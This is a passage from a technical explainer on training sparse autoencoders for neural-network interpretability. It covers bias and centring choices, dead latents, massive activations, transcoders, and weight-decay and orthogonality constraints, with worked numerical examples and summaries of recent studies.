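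An encoder and decoder that start tied can still diverge during training, and absorption can still occur. In the synthetic experiment, the autoencoder absorbed the three specific features even though it had started at the correct solution, with every encoder row pointing along its decoder column. Recording the cosine between each latent's row and column during training is useful because it starts at 1 and falls as the two diverge. A large fall for a general latent, together with a row that leans away from a more specific latent's column, is a good reason to check for absorption on labelled examples. The starting point can also affect whether two training runs find the same latents, which the section on added constraints covers. The crosstalk that remains affects what happens when someone edits the code.

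## Choosing the bias terms

Almost every sparse autoencoder has an encoder bias, but designs differ in how they use the decoder bias $b_{\text{dec}}$. There are four common arrangements:

| Option | Pre-activations | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| No decoder bias | $W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$ | $W_{\text{dec}}f$ |
| Decoder bias alone | $W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}$ | $W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$ |
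| Decoder bias, also subtracted from the input | $W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}$ | $W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$ |
| Fixed offset $c$ | $W_{\text{enc}}(x - c) + b_{\text{enc}}$ | $W_{\text{dec}}f + c$ |

A pre-encoder bias is a vector that the autoencoder subtracts from its input. In the third row this vector is the decoder bias, which changes during training, while in the fourth it is a constant, usually the mean or median of the data. Some designs subtract a fixed mean and also learn a decoder bias.

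### What each bias does

The encoder bias sets how strong a latent's input has to be before the latent activates, as in the crosstalk examples.

The decoder bias is the reconstruction when no latent is active, and Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, define it in exactly this way. Every other reconstruction starts from this point and adds columns to it. Since activations cannot be negative, the best starting point is usually not the mean of the data. For a given code, setting the derivative of the squared error to zero gives

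$$b_{\text{dec}} = \mathbb{E}[x] - W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbb{E}[f],$$

which is the mean minus the average contribution of the latents.

Suppose every activation in the two-column example contains a constant $(10,\ 0)$. The first feature occurs on 30% of inputs with strength 2, and the second on 10% with strength 1. The mean is then $(10.66,\ 0.08)$, but the right decoder bias is $(10,\ 0)$. If the bias were fixed at the mean, subtracting it from an input with no features would leave $(-0.66,\ -0.08)$, which the two columns cannot reconstruct because both would need negative coefficients. The mean is therefore a reasonable initial value for a trained bias, but slightly wrong for a fixed one.

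Without a decoder bias, a latent has to supply the constant offset. A latent with an encoder row of zeros, an encoder bias of 10 and the decoder column $(1,\ 0)$ adds $(10,\ 0)$ to every reconstruction. Because it is active on every input, it raises L0 by 1, or takes up one of the $k$ places under TopK. With $\lambda = 0.32$, its L1 penalty is about 3.2 on every input, more than three times the 0.96 for the code $(2,\ 1)$, and shrinkage reduces the offset to 9.84. A decoder bias avoids these problems because it is not included in L0 or the penalty.

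Instead of learning a separate latent for the offset, the autoencoder could use the latent for $d_1$, with an activation of 10 when its feature is absent and 12 when it is present. That latent would always be active, so anyone who checked only whether it was on would conclude that the feature was present in every input.

### Why the subtraction adds no expressive power

Multiplying out the pre-activations in the third row of the table gives

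$$W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + \left(b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}\,b_{\text{dec}}\right).$$

Subtracting the decoder bias from the encoder's input shifts each latent's pre-activation by a constant, which an ordinary encoder bias can absorb. Replacing $b_{\text{enc}}$ with $b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}}$ and dropping the subtraction leaves every pre-activation unchanged. The code, the reconstruction and the sparsity penalty therefore stay the same too, whether the activation function is ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK. Adding $W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}}$ to the encoder bias and restoring the subtraction converts in the other direction. Autoencoders with and without the subtraction can therefore represent the same functions, whether their weights are tied or untied.

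The argument holds only if the encoder has a bias that can absorb the constant. Without one, the subtraction is the only source of offsets in the encoder, so removing it changes what the autoencoder can compute.

Training can still go differently, for two reasons. The first is that the same initial biases can give the two encoders different pre-activations. If $b_{\text{dec}}$ starts at some vector $c$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$ at zero, the encoder with the subtraction starts with pre-activations $w_i\cdot(x - c)$ and the encoder without it starts with $w_i\cdot x$. Initializing the second encoder's bias to $-W_{\text{enc}}c$ removes this difference.

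Subtracting $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the encoder's input can also revive dead latents. A ReLU latent that is inactive on every input gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss. Without the subtraction, the only parameters in its pre-activation are its own encoder row and bias, so it stays dead unless an extra loss or resampling revives it. With the subtraction, its pre-activation also depends on $b_{\text{dec}}$, which continues to train and can shift enough to make the latent active again.

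Bricken and colleagues used the subtraction in 2023, after finding in toy models that the bias terms affected performance considerably. They describe the result as subtracting a fixed vector from all the activations and then training an autoencoder whose only bias is in the encoder. Their decoder bias is usually described as starting at the geometric median of the activations, explained below, although a later study describes it as starting at the mean. By April 2024, Anthropic had dropped the subtraction and started both biases at zero.

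Anthropic's January 2025 recipe still starts the decoder bias at zero and subtracts nothing from the input, but it sets the encoder bias from data. For each latent, it picks the constant that makes the latent active on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of a sample of inputs, so that about 10,000 latents are active on an average input when training begins. Anthropic considers this step important for avoiding dead latents. The step also compensates for the input mean in the encoder without computing it, because a latent whose encoder row gives a large constant response receives a bias that cancels most of that response. The first reconstructions still lack the mean, because the decoder bias starts at zero.

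### A large mean at the start of training

Let the activations have the mean $(10,\ 0)$, and let each one differ from it by a signal of length 1 in some direction. Take two encoder rows of length 1, with no biases:

| Encoder row | Response to the mean | Range over all inputs | Active on |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.8, 0.6) | −8 | −9 to −7 | no inputs |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 8 | 7 to 9 | all inputs |

Neither latent is on for some inputs and off for others. Subtracting $(10,\ 0)$ first brings both ranges to between −1 and 1. If the signals point in all directions equally often, each latent is then active on half the inputs. Without the subtraction, a randomly chosen row in this plane has a 47% chance of never activating, a 47% chance of always activating, and a 6% chance of activating on some inputs but not others.

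In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) traced many dead latents in real autoencoders to this effect. They trained TopK autoencoders with the same settings on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but 72% did on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within a single protein model, ESM3, the share ranged from under 20% to over 80% depending on the layer.

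In the layers with many dead latents, a few coordinates had large values that barely changed from one input to the next. The study measures this with

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\lVert\sigma\rVert},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean activation vector and $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. In the example above, $\gamma$ is 10.

A short calculation predicts the share of dead latents from $\gamma$ alone. For a random encoder row of length 1, the response to the mean is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. The part of the response that varies with the input has a standard deviation of $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{n}$. Over $N$ inputs, the largest varying response is about $C$ of its standard deviations, where $C$ is 4.26 for $N = 100{,}000$. A latent whose response to the mean is further below zero than that will never activate, and the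 probability of this is

$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The dimension $n$ has cancelled out. For very large $\gamma$ the probability approaches one half, since only the sign of the response to the mean still matters.

TopK sets a higher bar, because a latent also has to beat its competitors. When $\gamma$ is large, the same $k$ latents have the largest responses on nearly every input, and the probability of never being among them is approximately

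$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad t_k = \Phi^{-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{m}\right).$$

With $k = 64$ and $m = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 5$, about 20% of latents never rise above zero and 94% never reach the top 64. At $\gamma = 15$, 39% never rise above zero and 98% never reach the top 64. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of latents there were dead before training began, as calculated.

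Across 454 layers of 19 models, the rank correlation between $\gamma$ and the initial share of dead latents was 0.82 for latents that never rise above zero and 0.89 for those that never reach the top $k$. The formula predicts too many dead latents in layers where a few inputs produce unusually strong responses. In one such layer of ESM3, the largest varying response was typically 8 standard deviations rather than 4.3, enough to activate many latents that the formula counts as dead.

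$\gamma$ is best measured after scaling each activation vector to the same length, because differences in length between inputs inflate $\sigma$ and hide the problem. In DINOv3-7B, a large vision model, $\gamma$ measured without this scaling correlated negatively with dead latents.

### Whether training can repair a bad start

A learned bias could in principle absorb the mean and revive the dead latents. Simon and colleagues tested this on synthetic data in 50 dimensions. Five of 100 known features were active on each input, and one coordinate had a large constant added. Their autoencoders subtract the decoder bias from the input. At $\gamma = 20$, they compared ordinary training with training that held the bias at its starting value and training that added Gao and colleagues' extra loss for dead latents.

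Latents that had failed to enter the top $k$ recovered within about 200,000 steps in all three runs, so the bias played little part in their recovery. The latents that are always in the top $k$ at the start are those most aligned with the mean. They soon learn to reconstruct it, and their activations then fall, which lets other latents enter the top $k$.

None of the latents with permanently negative pre-activations recovered when the bias was held fixed. Their number fell slowly with a learned bias, but had not reached zero after two million steps. This agrees with the gradient argument above, since the bias is the only trainable quantity that can change the pre-activation of such a latent.

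The same argument suggests that a ReLU or TopK autoencoder with separate biases would do no better than the run with the fixed bias. Its decoder bias can learn the mean, but that bias does not appear in the dead latents' pre-activations. The study did not train this design, so this is a prediction from the algebra. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe uses separate biases, yet few latents died, probably because the activations had a small $\gamma$. Its 2025 recipe includes a loss on inactive latents, which gives them the gradient they would otherwise lack.

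The bias approached the mean slowly in these experiments, and more slowly for larger means. At $\gamma$ of 5 or less it reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At 20 it reached about 90% after two million, and at 30 or more only 50% to 70%. The bias was slow because the latents learned the mean first. An encoder weight multiplies the input, so a small change in the weight has a large effect when the input is large, while a change in the bias has the same effect at any scale. Once the latents reconstruct the mean, little error remains to train the bias. With all the weights frozen and only the bias trained, it reached 99% in about 120,000 steps.

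The length of the mean matters here as well as $\gamma$. AlphaFold3's mean has a length of about 80,000, while the ESM3 layer with the same $\gamma$ has a mean of length about 500. After equal training, AlphaFold3 still had 98% dead latents and ESM3 had 83%. Even if AlphaFold3's mean were spread evenly over its 384 coordinates, each entry of the bias would have to change by about 4,100. At a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, Adam would need some 40 million steps to move it that far. Scaling the whole dataset down by a constant reduces this distance but leaves $\gamma$ and the number of latents dead at initialization unchanged.

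The extra loss for dead latents helped by preventing new deaths, not by making the bias learn faster. It does not act on latents with negative pre-activations, so it cannot help those that were below zero from the start. When the latents that have captured the mean lower their activations, some others fall below zero, and at $\gamma = 20$ these deaths cancelled about half of the recovery. The extra loss kept most such latents alive up to a $\gamma$ of about 20, but not at 30.

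Starting the bias at the centre of the data keeps latents from dying. On one ESM3 layer without centring, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of ordinary training and about 25% with an extra loss. With a centred start, the share stayed near zero. A centred autoencoder with 2,048 latents also had at least one good detector for 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents had detectors for 73. On synthetic data with $\gamma = 40$, the average cosine between each true feature and its closest column was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

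The case for centring is weaker for language models. Centring made very little difference for GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and every language model in the study had some training configuration that left no dead latents. Still, a centred start adds no computation at run time, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Latents can also die for reasons that centring does not fix. In the genomic model Evo1, four of 4,096 principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most) contain 99% of the variance. Latents aligned with those four are always selected ahead of the others, and 73% of latents were dead at the start even after centring. Rescaling the data to have equal variance in every direction removed these deaths, but it also changes the loss, because errors in directions that used to be negligible now count as much as any others. A strong L1 penalty can kill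 latents too. At the highest penalty tried on one image model, about 80% died during training, although none were dead at the start.

Centring also helped JumpReLU autoencoders. On two image models, the share of dead latents fell from over 60% to zero. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1 it also fell to zero, but L0 rose above 640 when the target was 64, so the codes were much less sparse than intended.

### The mean or the geometric median

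The geometric median of a set of vectors is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. The mean instead minimises the total squared distance, so a few extreme vectors can shift it much more.

Suppose 1% of activations lie near $(1000,\ 0)$ and the rest lie within 1 of the origin. The mean is again about $(10,\ 0)$, but the ordinary inputs have no offset to correct. Subtracting the mean moves them to about $(-10,\ 0)$. The row $(-0.8,\ 0.6)$ then responds to every ordinary input with about 8, and the row $(0.8,\ 0.6)$ responds to none of them, so centring at the mean causes the problem it was meant to fix. The geometric median stays near the origin.

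For 15 of the 19 models, Simon and colleagues found that the mean and the median were nearly the same. In the other four, a few tokens with extremely long activation vectors made the mean between 1.7 and 5.5 times as long as the median. These are the shares of latents dead at the start of training, in the layer of each model where the choice mattered most:

| Model | No centring | Mean | Geometric median |
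|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

In three of the four models, subtracting the mean was worse than subtracting nothing. Computing the median took only 500 tokens, so it adds almost no work. Two of these models process text, so the median is the safer default for language models as well.

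The geometric median can also be closer to the right decoder bias when features are rare. In the earlier example with the constant $(10,\ 0)$, at least 60% of inputs contain no feature and lie exactly at that point. The median is therefore $(10,\ 0)$, while the mean is $(10.66,\ 0.08)$. Language model activations normally contain dozens of features, so this advantage is likely to be small in practice.

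### Massive activations

No constant offset can bring both groups in the last example to zero. After centring at the median, 1% of the inputs are still 1,000 away from zero. Language models produce such inputs through massive activations, which are extreme values in a few coordinates that appear on only some tokens, often the first one in a text. Later tokens attend to them, and the model depends on them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) studied their effect on autoencoders trained on ten language models.

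Delisle and Tan subtract the mean before training and start the decoder bias at zero, so their autoencoders have both a fixed offset and a learned one. The massive activations vary from token to token, so the first principal component still held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers, and the latents have to reconstruct that variation.

A TopK autoencoder can use its latents to add a vector such as $(1000,\ 0)$ in many ways. It can use one latent with the column $(1,\ 0)$ and an activation of 1,000, or two latents with the columns $(0.6,\ 0.8)$ and $(0.6,\ -0.8)$, each with an activation of about 833, so that their second coordinates cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, and TopK has no penalty on large activations that would favor one over the other. Training runs with different random seeds therefore learn different sets of latents.

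Each model had between 38 and 106 latents partly aligned with the first component, about 1% of its live latents. At most 2.6% of these aligned latents had a counterpart in another run, meaning a column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They still dominated the usual importance ranking, which is made by setting one latent at a time to zero and measuring how much the language model's predictions worsen. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

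The ranking is misleading because removing one of these latents breaks a cancellation. In the example, deleting the first of the two leaves about $(500,\ -667)$, so the reconstruction loses half of the large component and gains a large error in a direction where it should be zero. In four of the models, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that was perpendicular to the first component. This reproduced between 88% and 100% of the damage.

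The same component inflates the variance explained. In the example, it accounts for 99.99% of the variance, so an autoencoder could explain that much without reconstructing any of the ordinary signals. The autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained.

An L1 penalty removes most of the ambiguity because it favors the single latent, with an activation of 1,000, over the pair, with a total activation of about 1,667. This is an unusual case where penalizing large activations helps. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 latents with a counterpart from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in L0 or reconstruction. ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty scored between 95% and 100% on all the models tested.

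The remedy that Delisle and Tan propose works like a bias whose size depends on the input. If $v_1$ is the unit vector along the first component, the encoder receives the centred activation with that component removed, and the output is

$$\hat{x} = \mu + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{dec}}f + \left(v_1\cdot(x - \mu)\right)v_1 .$$

With this bypass, the share of top latents with a counterpart rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. Qwen-2.5-7B gained the most in accuracy: its error outside the first component fell by 33.9%, while the other affected models saw reductions of between 0.8% and 4.9%. The bypass helps partly because it frees latents for other uses. In the standard autoencoders for three of the models, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations had columns at least slightly aligned with the first component. But the average accuracy of simple classifiers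 built on the latents changed by less than one percentage point on four text classification tasks.

Initializing a single column along $v_1$ is an alternative that takes less compute, and it reduced the number of competing latents in GPT-2 from 65 to one. But only 68% of the top latents then had a counterpart, and the error outside the first component rose by about a tenth. Leaving out the first token of each text works for some models but not others. It reduced the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

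The two studies therefore call for different treatment of the bias. An offset shared by all inputs belongs in the decoder bias from the start of training. A large component that only some inputs have needs a bypass, a filter on the training data or a penalty on large activations, because no starting value for the bias will remove it. Delisle and Tan used the mean, which is a poor centre when there are extreme tokens. Repeating their experiment with the geometric median would show whether some of the trouble came from the centring.

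### Designs that leave a bias out

Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, omit the pre-encoder bias but keep a decoder bias. They trained autoencoders with 512 latents on small networks that solve differential equations. Before training, they subtracted each neuron's mean and divided by its standard deviation, which they argue makes a pre-encoder bias unnecessary. The algebra supports this, because the mean is zero when training starts and the encoder bias can absorb any offset that becomes useful later. None of their 54 autoencoders had a dead latent.

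Standardised inputs don't guarantee that result. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues applied the same standardisation to the activations of a model trained on neutrino telescope data. Their BatchTopK autoencoder had 286 dead latents until they added the extra loss for dead latents, which reduced the number to zero. They leave the decoder bias out of that extra loss because the main reconstruction already includes it.

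The case for omitting the decoder bias is stronger when zero has a meaning of its own. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) train autoencoders on differences between activations. They collect activations from two sets of texts, such as unsafe and safe responses, match each activation from the first set with a similar one from the second, and subtract. The average of such differences is a common kind of steering vector. They aim to split this vector into separate concepts so that users can remove the unwanted ones.

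Their autoencoder has an encoder bias but no decoder bias, and they do not centre the data. Every reconstruction is therefore a sum of decoder columns with non-negative weights. Centring would have subtracted most of the steering vector they want to decompose, because the mean of the differences is close to that vector. A decoder bias could have absorbed the same vector during training. Without either, some latents may be active on most inputs, but here those latents are useful because they show what the differences have in common.

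### Encoding a difference vector

Passing a steering vector through an autoencoder trained only on ordinary activations gives a misleading result. *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) gives two reasons. Steering vectors lie outside the distribution of inputs that the autoencoder was trained on, and they can contain meaningful negative amounts of a feature, which a non-negative code cannot express.

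The two-column dictionary shows both problems. Let the decoder bias be $(10,\ 0)$, subtracted before encoding, and use the encoder rows $(1,\ -0.75)$ and $(0,\ 1.25)$ from the previous section. Take two activations and their difference:

| Vector | Value | Pre-activations | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | (13, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Second activation | (10.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
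| Difference, encoded directly | (2.4, −0.8) | (−7, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Difference, encoded without the bias | (2.4, −0.8) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |

The difference consists of 3 more of the first feature and 1 less of the second. Encoding it directly activates neither latent, and the decoder returns $(10,\ 0)$. The encoder subtracts an offset that the difference does not contain, because the constant part of the two activations cancelled in the subtraction. Leaving out the bias recovers the 3, but ReLU still discards the −1. With other encoder rows, subtracting the offset could instead activate latents unrelated to the difference.

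Encoding the two activations separately and subtracting their codes gives $(3,\ -1)$. Multiplying this difference by the decoder matrix, without the bias, returns $(2.4,\ -0.8)$ exactly. This method requires the original activations, and for a steering vector averaged over many texts, it requires averaging the codes over the same texts. If only the vector is available, its cosine with each decoder column keeps the sign, although crosstalk affects the cosine.

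### Separate offsets for transcoders

The input and output of a transcoder can have quite different means, so it needs one offset for each:

$$f = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(x - c_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

It is sensible to initialize $c_{\text{in}}$ to the geometric median of the inputs and $b_{\text{dec}}$ to that of the outputs. The encoder bias can absorb $c_{\text{in}}$ as before, and Anthropic's January 2025 recipe, which covers this case, subtracts nothing from the input.

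Code adapted from an autoencoder may still subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from the input. If the input and output have different dimensions, the program stops with an error. If the dimensions match, as they usually do for an MLP layer that reads from and writes to the residual stream, the program runs without an error. With an input mean of $(10,\ 0)$ and an output mean of $(0,\ 4)$, the subtraction would leave the encoder with an offset of $(10,\ -4)$, which is longer than the original offset of $(10,\ 0)$.

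## Weight decay, orthogonality and other added constraints

Many dictionaries have almost the same loss even when the columns have fixed length and the code is sparse. Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds, and so different initial weights, end with different columns. Researchers have therefore tried further constraints, some to make the columns more consistent between runs and others to reduce absorption.

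Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed. They matched the latents of the two runs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for autoencoders with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a run had no partner in any of the other eight. Many of these were interpretable, so a single run misses features that another run would find.

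The shared fraction fell as the dictionary or $k$ grew and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, both here and on massive activations.

Symmetry in the data is one possible reason that autoencoders with the same loss can have different dictionaries. Suppose the activations in some plane point in every direction equally often, and an autoencoder covers the plane with three decoder columns 120 degrees apart. Rotating the encoder rows and decoder columns together by 60 degrees leaves the average loss unchanged. But each new column has a cosine of only 0.5 with the nearest old one, so the two dictionaries share no latents.

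Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found a similar pattern in trained autoencoders. Latents that fail to reappear in other runs lie in subspaces that do reappear. These unstable latents tend to respond to rare surface forms in the text and have little effect on reconstruction, which depends mostly on the stable latents. The researchers built more stable autoencoders by pooling distinct latents from several runs, without reducing the variance explained.

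*A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports more optimistic results. On two embedding models, larger autoencoders recovered more stable features. That can happen even if the shared fraction of latents falls. For example, 40% of 10,000 latents is 4,000, while 30% of 100,000 is 30,000.

Agreement between runs also doesn't prove that a latent means anything, as Lamsiyah and colleagues point out. Two autoencoders with the same frozen random decoder would agree perfectly. Shared starting points can have a milder version of this effect. Paulo and Belrose learned that every autoencoder in Gemma Scope, Google's public collection, started from the same seed, and they suspect that this explains the good matches another group found between layers.

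### Weight decay with unit-norm columns

Weight decay adds the squared size of the weights to the loss:

$$\lambda_w\left(\lVert W_{\text{enc}}\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert_F^2\right),$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries. If every decoder column has length 1, then

$$\lVert W_{\text{dec}}\rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert d_i\rVert^2 = m,$$

which training cannot change. The penalty therefore acts on the encoder alone. Its gradient for a column is $2\lambda_w d_i$, which is parallel to the column, so gradient projection removes it. Code that only rescales the columns would still pass this gradient to Adam, which could turn the column slightly.

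The effect on the encoder depends on how common a feature is. Suppose a feature of strength $s$ occurs on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and its latent has the encoder row $g\,d$, where $d$ is the correct unit-norm column. With no other features or biases, the average loss is

$$p\,s^2(1-g)^2 + \lambda_w g^2, \qquad\text{lowest at}\qquad g = \frac{p\,s^2}{p\,s^2 + \lambda_w}.$$

With $s = 1$ and $\lambda_w = 10^{-4}$, a feature active on 1% of inputs keeps 99% of its activation. A feature active on one input in 10,000 keeps half, and a feature active on one in a million keeps 1%. TopK makes this worse, because a latent with a shrunken activation loses its place among the $k$ largest. It then gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, and weight decay shrinks its encoder row towards zero.

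Weight decay also pulls each encoder row towards its decoder column, because the shortest row that has a dot product of 1 with a unit-norm column is the column itself. The rows that cancel crosstalk in the two-column dictionary have a squared length of about 1.56 each, and the absorbed rows in the city example have a squared length of 2, compared with 1 for tied rows. Weight decay is therefore a mild form of tying that discourages useful corrections as well as absorption.

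### Weight decay on MNIST

In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) began by testing weight penalties on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Their autoencoders had 1,568 latents for 784 pixels and an L1 penalty on the activations. Without tied initialisation or unit-norm columns, squared (L2) weight decay produced a small group of latents whose encoder and decoder directions nearly coincided. These latents accounted for most of the reconstruction, and many looked like clean pen strokes.

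The next comparison used three seeds under each of six settings. In the L1 rows below, the training loss includes a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, in addition to the penalty on activations.

| Initialisation and columns | Weight penalty | Average best cosine | Best cosine above 0.7 | Shared, all latents | Shared, live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untied, free | none | 0.240 | 3.57% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
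| Untied, free | L1 | 0.326 | 4.66% | 3.21% | 0.60% |
| Untied, free | L2 | 0.506 | 7.38% | 4.91% | 2.90% |
| Tied, unit-norm | none | 0.478 | 48.28% | 1.74% | 1.74% |
| Tied, unit-norm | L1 | 0.549 | 51.62% | 14.07% | 14.10% |
| Tied, unit-norm | L2 | 0.386 | 42.88% | 12.54% | 22.50% |

Unusually, Jedryszek and Crook call a latent "live" if the cosine between its encoder row and decoder column exceeds 0.1, whether or not it activates. They also ignore the sign of the cosine when matching columns, although opposite columns represent different things when activations cannot be negative.

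L2 weight decay gave the best result for live latents, but L1 weight decay did slightly better over the whole dictionary. L2 lowered the average best cosine in the tied, unit-norm setting, probably because the average includes collapsed latents. The experiment switched on tied initialisation and unit-norm columns together, so it does not separate their effects.

### Weight decay on a language model

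For the language model experiments, Jedryszek and Crook trained autoencoders with 16,384 latents on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M. They kept tied initialisation and unit-norm columns throughout. In TopK autoencoders, L2 weight decay with $\lambda_w = 10^{-4}$ raised the fraction of live latents that were strictly shared from under 2% to about 35%. The improvement appeared at every $k$ from 40 to 320.

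But at $k = 40$ the number of live latents fell from 16,384 to 1,699, so the rise in the shared fraction from 2% to 35% corresponds to a rise from about 330 shared latents to about 600. Most of the increase in the fraction came from losing latents that the runs did not share.

Steering also improved with weight decay. The researchers drew 300 live latents at random from each autoencoder, generated an explanation for each latent, and added the latent's decoder column to the model's activations on three prompts. A language model then judged whether the output had moved towards the explained concept. The success rate was 6.3% without weight decay (57 of 900 attempts) and 13.0% with it (72 of 555).

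These rates count only latents with a valid explanation. All 300 latents from the ordinary autoencoder had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the regularised autoencoder did. If the other 115 counted as failures, the regularised autoencoder's rate would be 72 of 900, or 8.0%, which is too close to the ordinary autoencoder's 6.3% to establish a difference with samples of this size. The reported significance test also treats three prompts for the same latent as independent attempts, which probably overstates the evidence.

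Jedryszek and Crook suspect that most of weight decay's benefit comes from a smaller dictionary, and that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features. Paulo and Belrose's results support this, since smaller dictionaries agreed more across seeds without any weight decay. Jedryszek and Crook had expected weight decay to make the columns more orthogonal, but at $k = 40$ the average absolute cosine between live columns was 0.042 with weight decay and 0.043 without. They therefore attribute the better steering to pruning. Weight decay may still affect which latents survive in a way that a smaller dictionary would not, but they left that comparison to future work.

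The loss in reconstruction quality is hard to quantify because the paper measures how well Pythia predicts text with the reconstruction in place, but shows the result only in normalised charts alongside other benchmarks. Regularised autoencoders often achieved the best available trade-offs on these benchmarks. Anyone considering weight decay could sensibly train a small ordinary dictionary first, because it takes less compute and makes the loss of coverage explicit.

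### Orthogonality penalties

Absorption leaves the specific latent's column pointing partly the same way as the general latent's. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, try to prevent this by penalising similar columns directly. At each step they divide the latents at random into equal groups of about 8,192 and add $\gamma L_{\text{orth}}$ to the loss, with

$$L_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\max_{j \in C(i),\ j\neq i}\cos(d_i, d_j)\right)^2,$$

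where $C(i)$ is the group that contains latent $i$, and $\gamma = 0.25$. The penalty looks only at each column's nearest neighbour in its group. With 65,536 latents there are eight groups, so two given columns meet about once every eight steps. The groups keep the cost proportional to $m$ instead of $m^2$. Computing the penalty on every fifth step, with $\gamma$ five times as large, worked about equally well.

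In the city example, the absorbed columns have a cosine of 0.71, so $L_{\text{orth}}$ is 0.5 and the extra loss is 0.125. With $\lambda = 0.32$, absorption reduces the average L1 penalty by only 0.019, so the separate columns $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$ now have the lower loss.

Korznikov and colleagues built their method on BatchTopK and compared it with ordinary BatchTopK and matryoshka autoencoders. All of them had 65,536 latents and an L0 of 70. These are the results for layer 20 of two language models:

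| Model | Autoencoder | Variance explained | Absorption rate | Average cosine with nearest column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.354 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.112 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.148 | 0.327 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.070 | 0.107 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.022 | 0.149 |

The penalty cut absorption by more than half and lowered the variance explained by 0.007 in each model. The matryoshka autoencoders had far less absorption than that, but their variance explained fell by 0.032 and 0.047 in the two models. At layer 12 of Gemma, where the researchers ran their main experiments, the penalty reduced absorption by 65%. Automated ratings of how well explanations fit the latents stayed about the same.

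The penalised columns are nearly as spread out as they can usefully be. After training, their average cosine with the nearest neighbour is 0.112, compared with about 0.09 for 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

Korznikov and colleagues also report less feature composition, in which one latent stands for a combination of concepts such as "red square". They measure it by training a second, smaller autoencoder on the decoder columns and checking how much of the columns' variance it explains. This is weaker evidence than the absorption result, because columns that a penalty has pushed apart are harder to compress whether or not they represent simpler concepts.

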